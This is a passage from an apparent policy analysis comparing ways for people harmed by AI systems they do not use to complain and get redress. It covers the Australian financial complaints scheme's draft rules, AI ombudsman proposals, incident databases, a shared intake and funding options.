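It is not yet clear how AFCA will divide responsibility. It may split liability between companies, taking account of rules the government is writing, but the current draft of those rules does not cover how to split liability. If a victim loses A$30,000 and all three companies made mistakes, AFCA could make each pay A$10,000, or make the bank pay more because it had the last chance to stop the payment. Until there is a rule or a few published decisions, companies will have good reason to argue about their share in every case.

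The compensation limits could encourage complainants to name as many companies as possible. The draft caps compensation for direct losses at A$1,263,000 per scam, however many companies are involved, but caps compensation for distress and similar harm at A$12,600 per company. A victim could receive up to A$37,800 for distress if three companies were at fault. AFCA can remove a company that does not belong in the case. An AI scheme would often face this problem, because distress is the main harm in many deepfake cases.

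AFCA could also order a company to compensate people who never complained, and would have to report systemic issues to three regulators. Its decisions would name the company, and would bind it if the complainant accepts them. Mallesons objects that the powers over systemic issues have no defined limits. That worry is reasonable for a company, but a scheme without such powers could help only the people who find it.

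Even this scheme may leave out some non-users. The complainant must be a "consumer" of a regulated service, which might not include a woman whose photograph scammers put in a fake advertisement. AFCA already hears complaints from fraud victims who are not customers of the receiving bank, so the obstacle is the rule's wording. The scheme's task is also easier than an AI scheme's would be, because it covers one kind of wrongdoing in three industries, while AI could affect any industry.

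### A new ombudsman for AI

Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* describes a 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that proposed an AI ombudsman. Under the proposal, anyone harmed by an AI system could complain to the agency that oversees it or go to court. The ombudsman would resolve complaints and keep a public record of incidents so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes. The researchers also wanted to strengthen civil society groups because they had uncovered most of the harmful or biased systems found in the preceding years.

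A bill before New York City's council, proposed in May 2026, would create a more modest body, an office of AI oversight inside the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). The office would run an online portal, respond to complaints that someone had used AI in breach of the consumer laws the department enforces, and recommend enforcement. It would be closer to a regulator's complaints desk than to an ombudsman, because it would belong to the department that decides whether to act. A tenant or job applicant could use it only if one of those laws covered what had happened.

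The department already takes complaints about hiring software. Since July 2023 it has enforced a city law that requires employers to have such software audited for bias and to tell candidates it is being used. Hoodline (2026) reports that state auditors who reviewed this work urged the city to improve how it routes complaints, strengthen its technical review and look for employers who do not report themselves. A new office could fix these weaknesses, but the department could also fix them with more staff and better training.

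An AI ombudsman would have clear advantages in handling complaints that belong to no obvious sector, such as the Munich publishers' complaint about a false search summary. It could hire people who know how to test a model, and a law could give it power over both developers and deployers. But it would have to learn about housing, hiring and road safety from scratch.

An AI ombudsman would also have to decide what counts as AI, and might turn Arroyo away after months of work because CrimSAFE was too simple to qualify. A housing ombudsman would not need to decide this. As companies add AI to ordinary software, the question will become harder to answer and less useful, and an ombudsman that took every case involving AI could end up duplicating the work of all the others.

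### A body that collects incident reports

Several public databases already collect reports of AI harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. All three accept submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds that such databases lack industry and government backing and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

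A database can record that a landlord rejected a tenant after a screening report, but it can't make the landlord reveal its screening settings, make the developer reveal how it matched the record to the tenant, or get the tenant a home.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining three kinds of reporting in one national framework. *Mandatory* reporting would require companies to report certain incidents. *Voluntary* reporting would let people and organisations report others under clear guidelines. *Citizen* reporting would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three would use the same basic categories, and an independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, much as accident investigators do in transport. CSET would combine them because each misses a lot by itself. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting left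 incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare.

Wei and Heim list seven choices that designers of such a system must make. The last column applies them to a channel for non-users.

| Choice | Options | What would suit non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding companies accountable | Both, although the two can conflict |
| Who reports, and to whom | Victims, users, companies, employees or others may report to a company, a government body or another organisation | Anyone affected reports to an independent body |
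| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety for the cyclist and rights for a tenant who faces discrimination; stolen models belong elsewhere |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, because non-users seldom see the earlier stages |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for the public, mandatory for companies in serious cases |
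| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential if the person wants a remedy; anonymous if they only want to warn others |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, publishing it, auditing the company or regulatory action | Any of these, plus a decision on the person's own case |

A screening tool that matches criminal records by name alone illustrates the fourth choice. The tool is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when a landlord uses it on someone with a common name. If the tool attaches a stranger's record to the applicant, the result is a near miss if the landlord notices the error and harm if the landlord refuses the applicant because of it. Near misses can be very common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody. But an applicant who gets the flat will never know about the error, so landlords and developers have to report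 near misses.

Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. For this reason, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs American aviation's confidential safety reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part in a railway system modeled on it. Wei and Heim doubt that this approach would suit AI, where developers compete fiercely and guard technical information.

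This conflict mainly concerns people who report their own mistakes, so it counts less against the Berkeley plan, which gave one ombudsman both jobs, than it might seem. A rejected tenant has done nothing wrong, so the possibility of a fine for the developer is no reason for the tenant not to complain. AFCA already resolves complaints and reports systemic issues to regulators. A channel for non-users can do the same, as long as engineers can report their own near misses elsewhere.

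### The options compared

| | Existing ombudsmen | One scheme for several industries | New AI ombudsman | Incident-reporting body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Often limited to customers unless the rules change | Depends on the rules; may still require a "consumer" | Could include anyone affected from the start | Anyone can report, but nobody gets a decision |
| Expertise | Knows the setting but little about models | Knows how companies in a chain work together | Knows models but must learn each setting | Knows causes and patterns, not what is fair to one person |
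| Access to evidence | Good from members, poor from outside developers | Good from every member | Good if the law covers developers and deployers | Poor unless companies have to report |
| Independence | Established, though industry often pays | Similar | Untested, and weak inside an enforcement department | Strong if it does not regulate anyone |
| Cost | Low at first, but each office needs AI specialists | Moderate, because members have to join and learn the process | High, because everything is new | Low per report, because nobody decides cases |
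| Combining complaints | Poor without shared records | Good across its industries | Good for whatever it accepts as AI | Good if everyone uses the same categories |

None of the four does well on everything. The existing ombudsmen are weakest at combining complaints and getting evidence from developers, and both weaknesses can be fixed without replacing the ombudsmen.

### One place to complain, several places to decide

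A shared intake would give people one form, website and phone number, and pass each case to the body best able to decide it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does something similar for emergencies. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the responsible agency, so callers do not have to know which agency to contact.

For the four cases, the intake would work roughly as follows:

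- The rejected tenant's complaint goes to a housing ombudsman, which can question the developer as well as the landlord.
- The deepfake goes at once to whoever can order its removal, and a report on the tool goes to its regulator.
- The cyclist's complaint goes to the road-safety regulator, which can look for a fault in the car, while an insurer or a court decides who pays.
- The false search summary has no natural home in most countries, so a small AI team at the intake decides it.

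That team could also test models for the other bodies. If a housing ombudsman and an employment ombudsman both received complaints about the same model, the team would examine it once, and each ombudsman would decide what was fair in its own setting.

The intake should keep a coded record of every complaint after passing it on. In the earlier screening example, one office with all the complaints was much better at noticing a fault than ten offices with separate records. A shared record would bring the same benefit without moving any investigators.

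Cases can get lost between offices, so the receiving body should have to accept or return each one within, say, five working days. If it returns a case, the intake office should find another body to take it, without making the complainant start again.

Many complaints will never reach the intake directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A tenant will also complain to the landlord first, if she complains at all. Landlords and employers should have to tell the intake about any complaint that disputes a screening tool's output, even if they have settled it.

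Chatbots may help people find the right office, but they may also send complaints to the wrong one. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492. Whoever runs a new channel should expect a similar gap and hire enough people to redirect the complaints that don't belong there.

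### Who should pay

Funding could come from a fee for each case, a levy on the industry or general taxation, and each source affects how the channel operates.

With a *case fee*, companies that cause more complaints pay more, which gives them a reason to fix faults. But the fee also tempts firms to settle weak complaints cheaply, and it can distort the scheme's own priorities because preventing complaints reduces its income. At the Financial Ombudsman Service's fee of £650 a case, a scheme that persuades a developer to fix a fault before it leads to 300 complaints gives up £195,000. The scheme also has fewer complaints to investigate, but it can't reduce its staff immediately.

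A *levy* is steadier and can pay for work outside individual cases, such as looking for patterns across complaints. Suppose an office handles 4,000 complaints about tenant screening a year at £1,174 each, the Financial Ombudsman Service's latest cost per case. That comes to about £4.7 million, or 47p per screening report if the industry sells ten million a year. A careful company would pay as much per report as a careless one, and landlords might pass the 47p on to applicants, the non-users the channel is meant to protect.

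A levy on each report would also make companies declare how many people they screen, a number the office needs in order to calculate complaint rates. A company that understated this number to save money would make its complaint rate look higher.

Taxes can cover cases where no company will pay, such as harm from an image tool run anonymously. But governments use AI too, and an office that criticises a benefits agency depends on the politicians in charge of that agency for next year's budget.

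A mixture of funding sources would probably work best. A levy would fund the intake and the search for patterns, case fees would cover part of each investigation, and taxes would pay for complaints with nobody to charge. However the channel is funded, someone independent of both the companies and the government should set its budget.

### Is another body needed?

Some overlap between complaint bodies is useful. Wei and Heim describe how American aviation collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the main database and added detail to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Duplication is wasteful when two offices investigate the same question, which a shared record can prevent.

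The cost to small developers is a more serious objection, and there seem to be no good estimates of it. A company with three employees would have to name a contact, keep records and answer questions. It could be exempt from the levy below a certain number of uses and from fees for its first few cases. These exemptions would also protect a landlord with a dozen flats. But small companies should still have to keep records and answer complaints, because two people can run an app that makes thousands of deepfakes.

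People will try to game any scheme that pays compensation. AFCA's draft rules would let it refuse a complaint that it reasonably suspects was made using a victim's stolen identity. Companies can game a scheme too. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), which found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Similarly, if an AI scheme covered only "fully automated" decisions, a landlord could avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal.

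Complaints are still needed alongside testing, audits and courts. Testing is better at finding faults before anyone suffers and at exposing the wrong predictions that complaints seldom reveal. But somebody has to decide which tool to test, and testers can miss what happens when a hurried leasing agent reads the words "Record(s) Found". New York's hiring law already requires audits, and the state auditor still wanted the city to handle complaints better.

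Courts can order disclosure, award damages and set a rule that other companies must follow. Australia is about to rely on them more. In November 2026 its parliament passed an online safety law that lets people sue digital services for harm, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The communications minister says it will also introduce ways to resolve disputes outside court, but it is not yet clear whether the TIO will run them. Johnson and Ambrose object in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (2026) that a right to sue leads to frivolous lawsuits. A likelier problem is that most non-users will never sue. Arroyo's case against CoreLogic took almost eight years, even though she had a fair housing group's support.
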